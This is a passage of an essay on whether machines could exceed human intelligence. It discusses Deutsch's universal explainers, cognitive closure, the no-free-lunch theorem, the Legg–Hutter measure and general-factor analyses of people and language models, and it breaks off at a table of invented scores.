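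People estimating an unfamiliar number often start from a figure they already have in mind and adjust it too little, a well-known bias called anchoring. If they stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the effort, they should adjust less when their time is more valuable and more when mistakes have worse consequences. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects in two experiments published in 2018.

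Results like these suggest that some human shortcuts are close to the best available to a human brain, but they don't establish this for human thinking in general. Simon warned in 1955 that the approximations organisms use may not be the best even for their own computing capacity. Critics also complain that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal if they are free to choose the penalties for things like thinking time. Experiments that vary these penalties, like those on anchoring, partly answer this complaint.

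Bounded rationality doesn't support a ceiling at the human level, whether or not people make nearly the best possible use of their resources. If they do, a machine with more resources could do better, and if they don't, a machine with the same resources could do better by using them well.

The size of the improvement depends on the task. For example, an antiques dealer's first guess at the value of a vase might be wrong by £64. If each minute of thought halves the error and costs £3 of the dealer's time, he does best to stop after four minutes, with a total loss of £16, made up of £4 in error and £12 in time. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster at the same price per minute does best to go through 14 rounds of the same reasoning, which leaves an error of less than a penny and a total loss of about 5 pence. The machine would do much worse if it stopped after four rounds, as the dealer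 does. Still, even the fastest machine can't save more than £16 on that vase, because the dealer loses only £16.

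## Could a machine understand something that no human could?

A machine could beat people at planning, reading and calculating without ever having a thought that no human could understand. The best-known argument that machines could never have such thoughts comes from the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing. He thinks people and artificial minds will be able to understand the same things, and that any differences in what their hardware can do will come from speed and memory. Several philosophers reply that every mind has blind spots and that ours may be large.

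### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expected AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch took this to mean that AI would be capable of the same kinds of thinking as people, including science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil. His answer has one part about hardware and another about software.

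The hardware part of Deutsch's argument starts from universality, which people share with computers and which leaves speed and memory as the only hardware limits on a person. Deutsch accepts that these limits are real, since some travelling salesman problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks people can keep up with any rival, because they can use the technology behind a faster computer to speed up their own thinking.

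Deutsch argues that even if an ability such as love or mathematical insight needed a special brain region, that region would still be a computer. It would receive signals, send out others and adjust the levels of certain chemicals. A device that computed the same outputs could replace it, and a person born without the region could have the device fitted. By the same reasoning, people could add any special component that a machine turned out to have.

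The software part concerns concepts that people could never grasp, however much hardware they added. Deutsch says the astronomer Martin Rees believes such concepts exist. In Rees's view, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, aliens might understand something equally far beyond us. Deutsch himself argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues that a small improvement can turn a limited system into a universal one. For example, the Romans needed new symbols or ever longer rows of Ms to write larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump, and that there is no higher level.

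He told Patel that no experiment could refute this theory. He defends it by arguing that claims of limits are bad explanations, because the claim that a problem is beyond human understanding fits every unsolved problem equally well. He compares that claim to the theory that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and will imitate him for the next few minutes. He thinks we should believe in a limit only if somebody can explain why it exists, as logicians have done for undecidable propositions. Even an undecidable function in the laws of physics might not stop us from understanding them. Physicists couldn't calculate its values, but they could name it, use it in their equations and study its properties.

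This is a good reason to distrust claims that we will never solve a particular problem, but a weaker reason to think that we will eventually solve every problem. The comparison with numbers is also only an analogy. We know the rule for writing numbers and can see that it always produces another, but nobody knows the rule by which people think of explanations.

### Approximate Turing machines

Demis Hassabis also relied on universality in his dispute with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as LeCun's count of functions illustrates, but thought its basic design could still be general. He called brains and AI models "approximate Turing Machines" that could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented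 chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, even if they play chess imperfectly.

People and computers can only be approximately universal, because no system with a finite memory is strictly universal. Yampolskiy thinks some experts consider the human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis, but he notes that the thesis equates people with Turing machines only if they have unlimited resources. A person who fills one notebook can start another, but she will eventually run out of paper or time. A machine will too, though perhaps much later.

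Learning is also harder than computing. For any program that predicts the next digit in a row of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, a computer can produce a row by running the program and writing the opposite of each prediction. The program gets every digit of that row wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. So no single program can learn everything computable from examples.

If a brain works like a program, there is also a row of digits that a person with that brain would never learn to predict but that some other program would predict perfectly. This looks like the difference in range that Deutsch denies, but the example is contrived, because producing the row would require a working copy of the person's mind. She could also produce the digits herself if somebody explained how the row is made and gave her a description of her own brain, although simulating her former self with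 pen and paper would take an extremely long time.

Another version of the argument, from online debates about superintelligence, is about what a creature can be taught. An ant's brain might be hardware that could run any program, but nobody can teach an ant to follow an arbitrary one. People can learn to do this, and they also invented the idea. On this view, the last great step was from creatures that can learn only certain things to creatures that can learn anything, and a superintelligence would just be faster and have a better memory. If a concept is too big for human working memory, people can write parts of it down. The argument assumes that anyone who can carry out a program can also understand what it does.

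### A trillion steps by hand

A processor that does a billion operations a second would finish a program of 10^12 operations in about 17 minutes. A person who did one operation a second without stopping would need about 31,700 years, or nearly 400 lifetimes of 80 years. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right, she would need about 32 million years to imitate one second of another person's thinking.

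Now suppose that she has the time, and that the program translates a Chinese poem into Hungarian. She knows neither language. After 31,700 years she would have a good translation and no idea what the poem was about. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar example, the "Chinese room", to argue that computers don't understand anything. Many of his critics replied that the whole system of person, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if the person didn't. These critics accepted that a person can execute a program without understanding what it does. The universality of the brain's hardware is the best-supported part of Deutsch's argument, but it can't show that people are universal explainers.

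Deutsch would allow her to add hardware. An implant could do the trillion steps in a moment, but if it only delivered the translation, she would understand no more than before. To understand Chinese, she would need to connect the new knowledge to the rest of her thinking, so that she could hold a conversation or notice a mistake. We know of nothing that rules out such an implant. But if she kept adding hardware, most of her thinking would eventually happen in the added parts, and Chalmers would count her mind as artificial. Deutsch's argument would then show that a person could become something with a machine's range, and people who expect machines to surpass us could accept that.

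### Why can't everyone do quantum physics?

If all people are universal explainers, it is puzzling that so few understand quantum computing. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He said that people at this level couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could really explain quantum computing.

Deutsch answered that brain damage can limit a person's hardware, but that a difference affecting 24 per cent of the population must come from software, by which he means ideas, skills and interests. His example was Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work and would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence are in effect living in a different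 culture, and would have to learn much more than one skill to join his. The survey gives him some support, because it tested literacy in English and about a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants, some of whom may still have been learning the language.

Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what you would get by testing the same person on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond unconsciously to some feature that identical twins share. Patel objected that different sets of adoptive parents would all have to react to a trait that no researcher had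 identified.

Deutsch's reply does badly by his own standard. An unknown trait that leads to an unknown kind of treatment could explain almost any twin study, just as the hidden robot could explain anything Patel did. Inherited differences between brains are a simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation, although twin studies have weaknesses. For example, adoption agencies tend to place separated twins in similar homes. But inherited differences wouldn't refute universality. Someone with a slower brain or a poorer memory might still be able to understand everything that other people can, given enough time and paper. To refute it, we would need to find someone who still couldn't grasp an idea after unlimited time and excellent teaching, and nobody can run that experiment.

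Deutsch makes a more damaging concession when he guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody changed it neuron by neuron. If so, apes can't understand quantum mechanics mainly because of their software, and a mind with better software than ours might understand things that we can't. Deutsch rules this out because he thinks we have already made the jump to universality, but that is the claim in dispute.

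### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the term "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot.

To show how this could happen, McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. Nobody can see an atom, so this mind could never form the concept of one. It might notice that ice melts and iron rusts and wonder why, but it would never understand, even though nothing about ice or iron is mysterious in itself.

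McGinn thinks some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but that humans can't form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain won't reveal the connection either. He also argues from the example of bats, which perceive the world using echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences, and to understand that theory we would have to know what those experiences are like. McGinn thinks we can never know this, and concludes that we can never have the full theory.

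His later work gives a more general reason, as Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report in *The end of science?*. He conjectures that people understand things only by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. This works for chemistry and grammar, but he thinks consciousness isn't a combination of brain parts in this sense. If he is right, thinking by combining elements lets us form many ideas but prevents us from forming certain others.

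Noam Chomsky distinguishes between "problems", which human minds can solve, and "mysteries", which they can't. He considers it a truism that mysteries exist, because the brain is a biological organ and every organ has limits. Jerry Fodor thought any finite mind must have such limits, because its built-in structure restricts what it can represent. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument applies to machines as well. A machine might understand some things that we can't and be unable to understand others that we can.

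Predictions that people will never understand something have a poor record. In the seventeenth century, John Locke believed that people would never understand what makes matter solid. McGinn, who admires Locke's reasoning, admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

### Pencils and questions

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a hostile review of a book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that some things might always be beyond human understanding. But he objects that McGinn considers only what people can do with their brains alone. Dennett says an unaided brain probably couldn't grasp even long division, but people have pencils and paper, and now computers.

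Dennett also thinks McGinn's comparison with monkeys is misleading. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons or their answers, so it isn't puzzled, but we do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's remark that children are often in this position doesn't help much, since most children grow out of it.

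Dennett then argues against Chomsky and Fodor from one of their own favourite ideas, that humans can parse infinitely many sentences. If we can understand all the sentences of our language, he asks, why can't we understand the ones that solve the problem of consciousness? This shows a tension in their views, but understanding a sentence takes more than parsing it. Most adults can parse "Every finite integral domain is a field" without knowing what it means.

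Boudry and colleagues develop the point about tools and separate two things that McGinn tends to treat as one. People might be unable to produce a correct theory of some part of the world, or they might produce one and be unable to grasp it intuitively. Two of them had already made a similar distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). The tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, illustrates the second possibility. Joining each corner of one cube to the matching corner of another gives its 16 corners and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can prove much more about tesseracts, but probably none of them can picture one as they picture a cube.

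Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. So our bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence that we will never have a correct theory of it. Intuition can also improve. Experienced physicists often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, and they build new analogies on old ones. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which Newton had explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain.

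Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors conclude that people will never understand curved space-time, because human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. People have since come to understand it, although human biology has hardly changed. If science does have limits, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get slower and harder instead of stopping suddenly.

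They ask anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery to show that no combination of tools, notation and cooperation could bring us closer to solving it. McGinn can't show this, partly because he would need to know a lot about the solution. But the demand would be almost impossible to meet even for a genuine mystery, so McGinn's failure to meet it is little evidence that people can solve the problem.

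Their argument also shifts the comparison from individuals to the scientific community. No single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but they say the community as a whole does. A machine that grasped all those details would understand more of the discovery than any one physicist, but not more than the community.

### Questions we cannot ask

Dennett's point about the monkey is also worrying. The monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, so there may be things we don't understand that don't puzzle us either. David Wolpert (2022) extends this worry in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that responds to chemicals in the water, doesn't have the concept of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require something just as basic that we can't conceive of. He sets aside facts that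 we can conceive of but will never discover, such as the number of cells in a dinosaur that once lived where his house now stands.

He finds it suspicious that all human mathematics consists of finite rows of symbols from a finite list. Human language has the same form, and he thinks it developed mostly for conversation around a campfire. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this form were also enough to describe all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that scent trails were enough.

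This argument gives little reason to think that machines could surpass us. Everything in a digital computer's memory is also a finite row of symbols, so a superintelligence running on one would have the same restriction, although its rows could be much longer. Wolpert considers machines that could do more than any Turing machine, but nobody has built one or knows whether one could be built.

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. None of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth could fully understand physical reality, so we probably can't either. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has failed in all n cases so far a 1 in n + 2 chance of succeeding in the next. With a billion species, our chance would be about one in a billion. But the same calculation would give us a one in a billion chance of being able to write a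 book, since no other species has written one.

Wolpert is unsure whether tools can help. Writing and computers have greatly extended our original abilities, but he doubts they have given us any completely new kind. He suggests several ways we might find out what we are missing, such as brain implants or contact with aliens. The last is to ask our successors, who might be AI systems.

We would have trouble judging a machine's claim to understand something that no human could. If it explained what we were missing, we would be able to conceive of the thing after all. If it couldn't explain, we would have to look for indirect evidence. Wolpert suggests that events we call random might be predictable to a more capable mind. If a machine could predict exactly when a radioactive atom would decay, by a method that nobody could learn, that would be impressive evidence of a difference in range. Most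 physicists think such predictions are impossible for anyone.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematics offers a partial example of what Dennett asked for, a question that we understand with an answer that we don't. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. Other mathematicians could follow the strategy but not all the details. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through them and see that they are correct, but that Appel and Haken's proof was not.

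Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a more extreme example in 2016. Their problem was to colour every whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the computer's proof that none of them works took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years.

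People can still check a proof like this indirectly. Each step follows from earlier ones by simple rules, so a program can check the steps and a person can read the program. She then has good reason to believe the theorem without seeing why it is true. She can't be completely certain, but Wolpert thinks it conceivable that no intelligence could be completely certain of a proof, however many people and programs had checked it.

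There is also no general limit on how long the answer to a short question can be. In ordinary arithmetic, no program can calculate how long the shortest proof of a provable statement might be from the statement's length alone. If a program could, it could also determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. Some provable statements must therefore have proofs much too long for any person or machine to store, at least if the proofs use the same axioms.

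A machine might not understand the 200-terabyte proof any better than we do. The computers that produced it worked through the cases without an overview. A more intelligent machine might find an idea that reduced the proof to ten pages, but people could then read those pages too. If there is no such idea, the machine would remember more cases than we can, but there would be no deeper reason for it to grasp.

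An explanation that had a unifying idea but took 100 million pages to set out would be more of a problem for the range claim. At 500 pages a day, a person would need almost 550 years to read it. A team could divide up the pages, but then no member would understand how they all fitted together. We don't know of any explanation like this. Mathematicians often find ways to shorten long arguments, but nothing guarantees that they always can.

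### Range with and without a time limit

Deutsch would say that the 100 million pages are still within human range, because a person with a longer life or a better memory could read them. If we allow for longer lives and better memories, he has a strong case about computation, but his claim about understanding is still a conjecture. McGinn, Chomsky and Wolpert give reasons to think it could be false, but they haven't identified a thought that a machine could have and no human could. If they described one in full, Deutsch could cite the description as evidence that people can understand it.

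The answer changes if people have only one lifetime and their present brains. Griffiths puts a human life at less than a million hours, so some explanations must be too long for anyone to finish. A machine that could take one in as a whole would understand something that no individual person could, even if it had no kind of thought that we lack. If people had unlimited time, the machine would only perform better than they do, but it could also understand more than a person who dies at 80. The accountant who expects to follow any tax deduction once somebody has explained it may be right in principle, but she would have to take one on trust if the explanation took 550 years to read.

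## Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Saying that a machine is more intelligent than a person, or that no machine ever could be, seems to require a scale that measures both. Forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence need a scale too, because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) points out, the graph needs a quantity on its vertical axis. Several critics say that no such scale exists. If they are right, neither "smarter than humans" nor "human intelligence is the maximum" has a clear meaning. A machine could still beat people at every task on a list, and we could check this by comparing scores on each task.

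### A line-up of animals

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He objects to graphs that treat intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and then to a superintelligence beyond the top of the chart. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we could rank an octopus, a horse, a parrot and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, but nobody has a measurement that would do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly expects machines' abilities to be just as uneven, and thinks "extra-human" will describe them better than "superhuman".

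In the same article he asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. But there can't be a maximum unless intelligences can be ranked. For individual abilities, the answer is sometimes easy. People aren't at the maximum for arithmetic, for example.

Pinker reaches a similar conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball play is clever depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and a play that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He infers that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless.

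The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition and ask what it would take to express intelligence as a single number. Someone would have to list the types of task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results. One way of doing this might give the system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different score.

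Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that we don't see in people. They don't think that mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle proves a program lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody draws that conclusion about them. On a single scale, though, the mistake would place the program far below us. They are equally wary of inferring general intelligence from success, because a high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person but not in a machine. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker remarks that if a very high IQ score were enough for superintelligence, computers would have been superintelligent since the 1970s. A very short program could beat anyone at remembering strings of digits, and early AI programs could also win at vocabulary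 tests and pattern puzzles, but none of them could drive a car.

An overall score therefore depends on somebody's choice of weights, but that choice may not matter much. If the systems that do well at one task nearly always do well at the others, Model X and Model Y will produce mostly the same ranking, even if their scores differ. How similar the rankings are depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated, which can differ between people and machines.

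### Are people generalists?

Goldfeder and colleagues think the usual scale of intelligence is wrong to treat human intelligence as general. People call it general either because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or because people can specialise in anything from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both arguments are circular, because they define generality by what humans do. What comes easily to us is mostly what our ancestors needed to survive. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

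Yampolskiy begins *Human ≠ AGI* with a hypothetical company that announces a human-level AI. When a customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913, it fails, and the company explains that most people can't do this either. Nobody would deliberately build a machine with this limitation, and one that matched people at their best tasks would probably already be far better than them at arithmetic and memory. There may therefore never be a machine that is at the human level in everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider makes the same point about chatbots, which their makers would have to "dumb down" in some respects to match a normal human.

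Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test, since programs have learned to work out passwords from the sound of typing and to estimate a speaker's face from a voice recording. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on the travelling salesman problem. People are fairly good at finding a short route between cities, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited city.

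Yampolskiy's definition gives a good reason to deny that people are at the top of a scale of generality. But no machine could pass his test and reach the top either, because any program that learns to predict rows of digits fails on some row that another program gets right.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with adaptability, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is a better target for engineers because they can time it. But a system can learn languages quickly and juggling slowly, so its overall score still depends on how much weight each task gets. Goldfeder and colleagues count only "important" tasks, which requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

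### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Critics of general intelligence often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved for search problems in 1997. Suppose there are finitely many options, and an unknown function f gives each option one of finitely many values. A search method tries an option, sees its value, chooses another option that it hasn't tried yet, and so on for m trials. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a sees exactly the sequence of values d. The theorem states that for any two methods a₁ and a₂, any m and any d,

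Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible function f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both methods.

A case with three doors shows why. Behind each door is a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. A method opens two doors, and may choose the second based on what was behind the first. Whichever doors it opens, the results are 0 then 0 in two arrangements, 0 then 1 in two, 1 then 0 in two, and 1 then 1 in two. Every method therefore finds at least one 1 in exactly six of the eight arrangements. The values already found never restrict what is behind an unopened door, so a method can't use them to make a better choice.

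*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the no free lunch theorem for learning from examples. This version assumes that every function from cases to labels is equally likely. The paper shows that this assumption is odd, because someone who had seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years would have to consider a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

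The mathematics is correct, but it describes an average over worlds that are nearly all patternless. For example, one weather forecaster might always predict the same weather as yesterday, while another always predicts a change. Over all possible sequences of sunny and rainy days, each is right half the time. In a town where the weather stays the same on four days out of five, the first is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all worlds are equally likely absurd for any real situation, because it would make general learning futile, which contradicts experience. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the problems we want to solve share much structure, which neural networks are well suited to.

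Yampolskiy is wrong that an AI could avoid the theorem's limit by choosing among many algorithms. A rule for choosing algorithms, together with those algorithms, is itself an algorithm, with the same average performance as any other. But the theorem still allows an AI to do better than people on every problem that ever comes up, as long as it does worse on enough of the others to keep the average the same.

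Kelly relies on a looser principle, which he attributes to engineers: "You cannot optimize every dimension". He compares a mind that does everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to him and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who made the link to the no-free-lunch theorem explicit. It accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that a machine could give up a lot that we would never miss. A brain has to run a body and manage a social life on limited energy, and it evolved to reproduce, not to understand the world.

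Goldfeder and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that a specialised system will beat a general one with the same resources. But a general machine that lost to the best chess program and the best translation program might still beat every person at both chess and translation.

### A formula for intelligence in all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a universal scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They summed up many earlier definitions as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

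Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
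- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple environments. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. An agent that notices simple patterns therefore scores higher than one that doesn't, so the two no longer tie as they do under the no-free-lunch theorem.

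Goldfeder and colleagues reject the formula as infeasible because no finite system could be highly capable in all computable environments. The weights partly resolve this problem because they add up to a finite total, so a finite list of environments accounts for almost all of the score. That list may still be far too long for any real agent to master. The exact score is also impossible to calculate, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment.

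A worse problem is that scores depend on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure description lengths. Suppose that environment 1 takes 10 bits to describe on one computer and 12 on another, while environment 2 takes 12 and 10. Ann's robot gets full reward in environment 1 and nothing elsewhere, and Bob's gets full reward in environment 2 and nothing elsewhere. Ann's robot is then four times as intelligent as Bob's on the first computer and a quarter as intelligent on the second. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so description lengths differ by at most the translator's length. But even a 100-bit translator allows an environment's weight to differ between the two computers by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

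Jan Leike and Hutter later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective, because a suitable choice of reference machine can make a foolish agent score well and a capable one score badly. The formula can put every possible agent on one scale, but it offers many such scales, and choosing a reference machine is in effect choosing between Model X and Model Y.

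### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. The general factor, or g, is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of this correlation. One way to find it is principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

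The correlations between the tests determine the first component's share of the variance. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, it is (1 + 4.5)/10, or 55 per cent.

Krakauer cites a study in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The general factor also predicts how well people do in education and at work. Among people, then, Model X and Model Y agree fairly well, as long as both consist of tasks like those in the tests. This is also some evidence against Hoel's view that more of one mental ability usually means less of another.

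Scores on different mental tests can be correlated even if no single ability underlies them, as Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Spearman had attributed the correlations to a general mental energy, and others have suggested the speed of the brain's signals or a particular network of brain areas. But if the mind had 100 small skills that varied independently, and each test used 50 of them chosen at random, two tests would share about 25 skills and their scores would have a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55 per cent of the variation in scores, well inside the range for real people, although the model includes no general ability.

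Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a capacity that would cause it. The pattern is well established, but its cause is still disputed.

Pinker accepts psychometric g but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may well have better suspension and sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a supervehicle by extending it upwards. Sarah Constantin had asked, in reply to Pinker's first essay, whether g might still mean something beyond the highest human score. It might if a machine differed from a genius in the way a genius differs from an average person, but there is no particular reason to expect this. Chollet adds that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, because a task that everybody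 failed would be useless for comparing people.

### The general factor in language models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

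*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In the first, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. In the second, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors. The largest, which they called comprehension, correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51.

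| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

The methods differ, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but all three for models are higher than the usual range for people. This doesn't mean that language models have more general intelligence than people. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes scores on any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*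 attributes its single factor partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is declining. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. Among seven from the next six months, it accounted for 77 per cent. He attributes the drop to companies making more specialised models. Seven models are very few for such a comparison, and for the period after September 2024 he had only four, too few to test whether there was a second factor.

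He also removed the general factor and looked at the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he suggests that progress on one ability comes at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation may result from the calculation itself. Once we subtract what a model's five scores have in common, the remainders add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Five remainders of equal size with no other connection would have an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, and so were school arithmetic and programming.

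The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a different method to put models on a single scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores, assuming that a model's score is about 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If s is 0.1, a model 20 points higher should score 88 per cent. Epoch can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, such as an old model and a new one, provided that other models' results link those tests. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so the ratio between the two scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more intelligent.

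Moravec described the progress of machines in much the same way, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Growing computing power was a flood that slowly covered the land. The water has one level, just as a model has one score on Epoch's index, but the height of the land varies. So even if one number described machines perfectly, no single value would mark "the human level".

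A common factor shows that one number predicts much of how members of the tested group do on the tests used, but not that the same number would work for a different group. Suppose language models that improve at law exams always improve at programming but never at calming a frightened child. Among people, these three abilities might be correlated very differently. Models and people would then each have a good scale, but a person's place on the models' scale would tell us very little about her.

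### Passing people without a scale

Imagine an accountant and two tax programs, with invented marks out of 100 for three parts of the job.

| | Finding deductions | Avoiding errors | Reassuring clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Program A | 90 | 95 | 75 |
| Program B | 99 | 99 | 40 |

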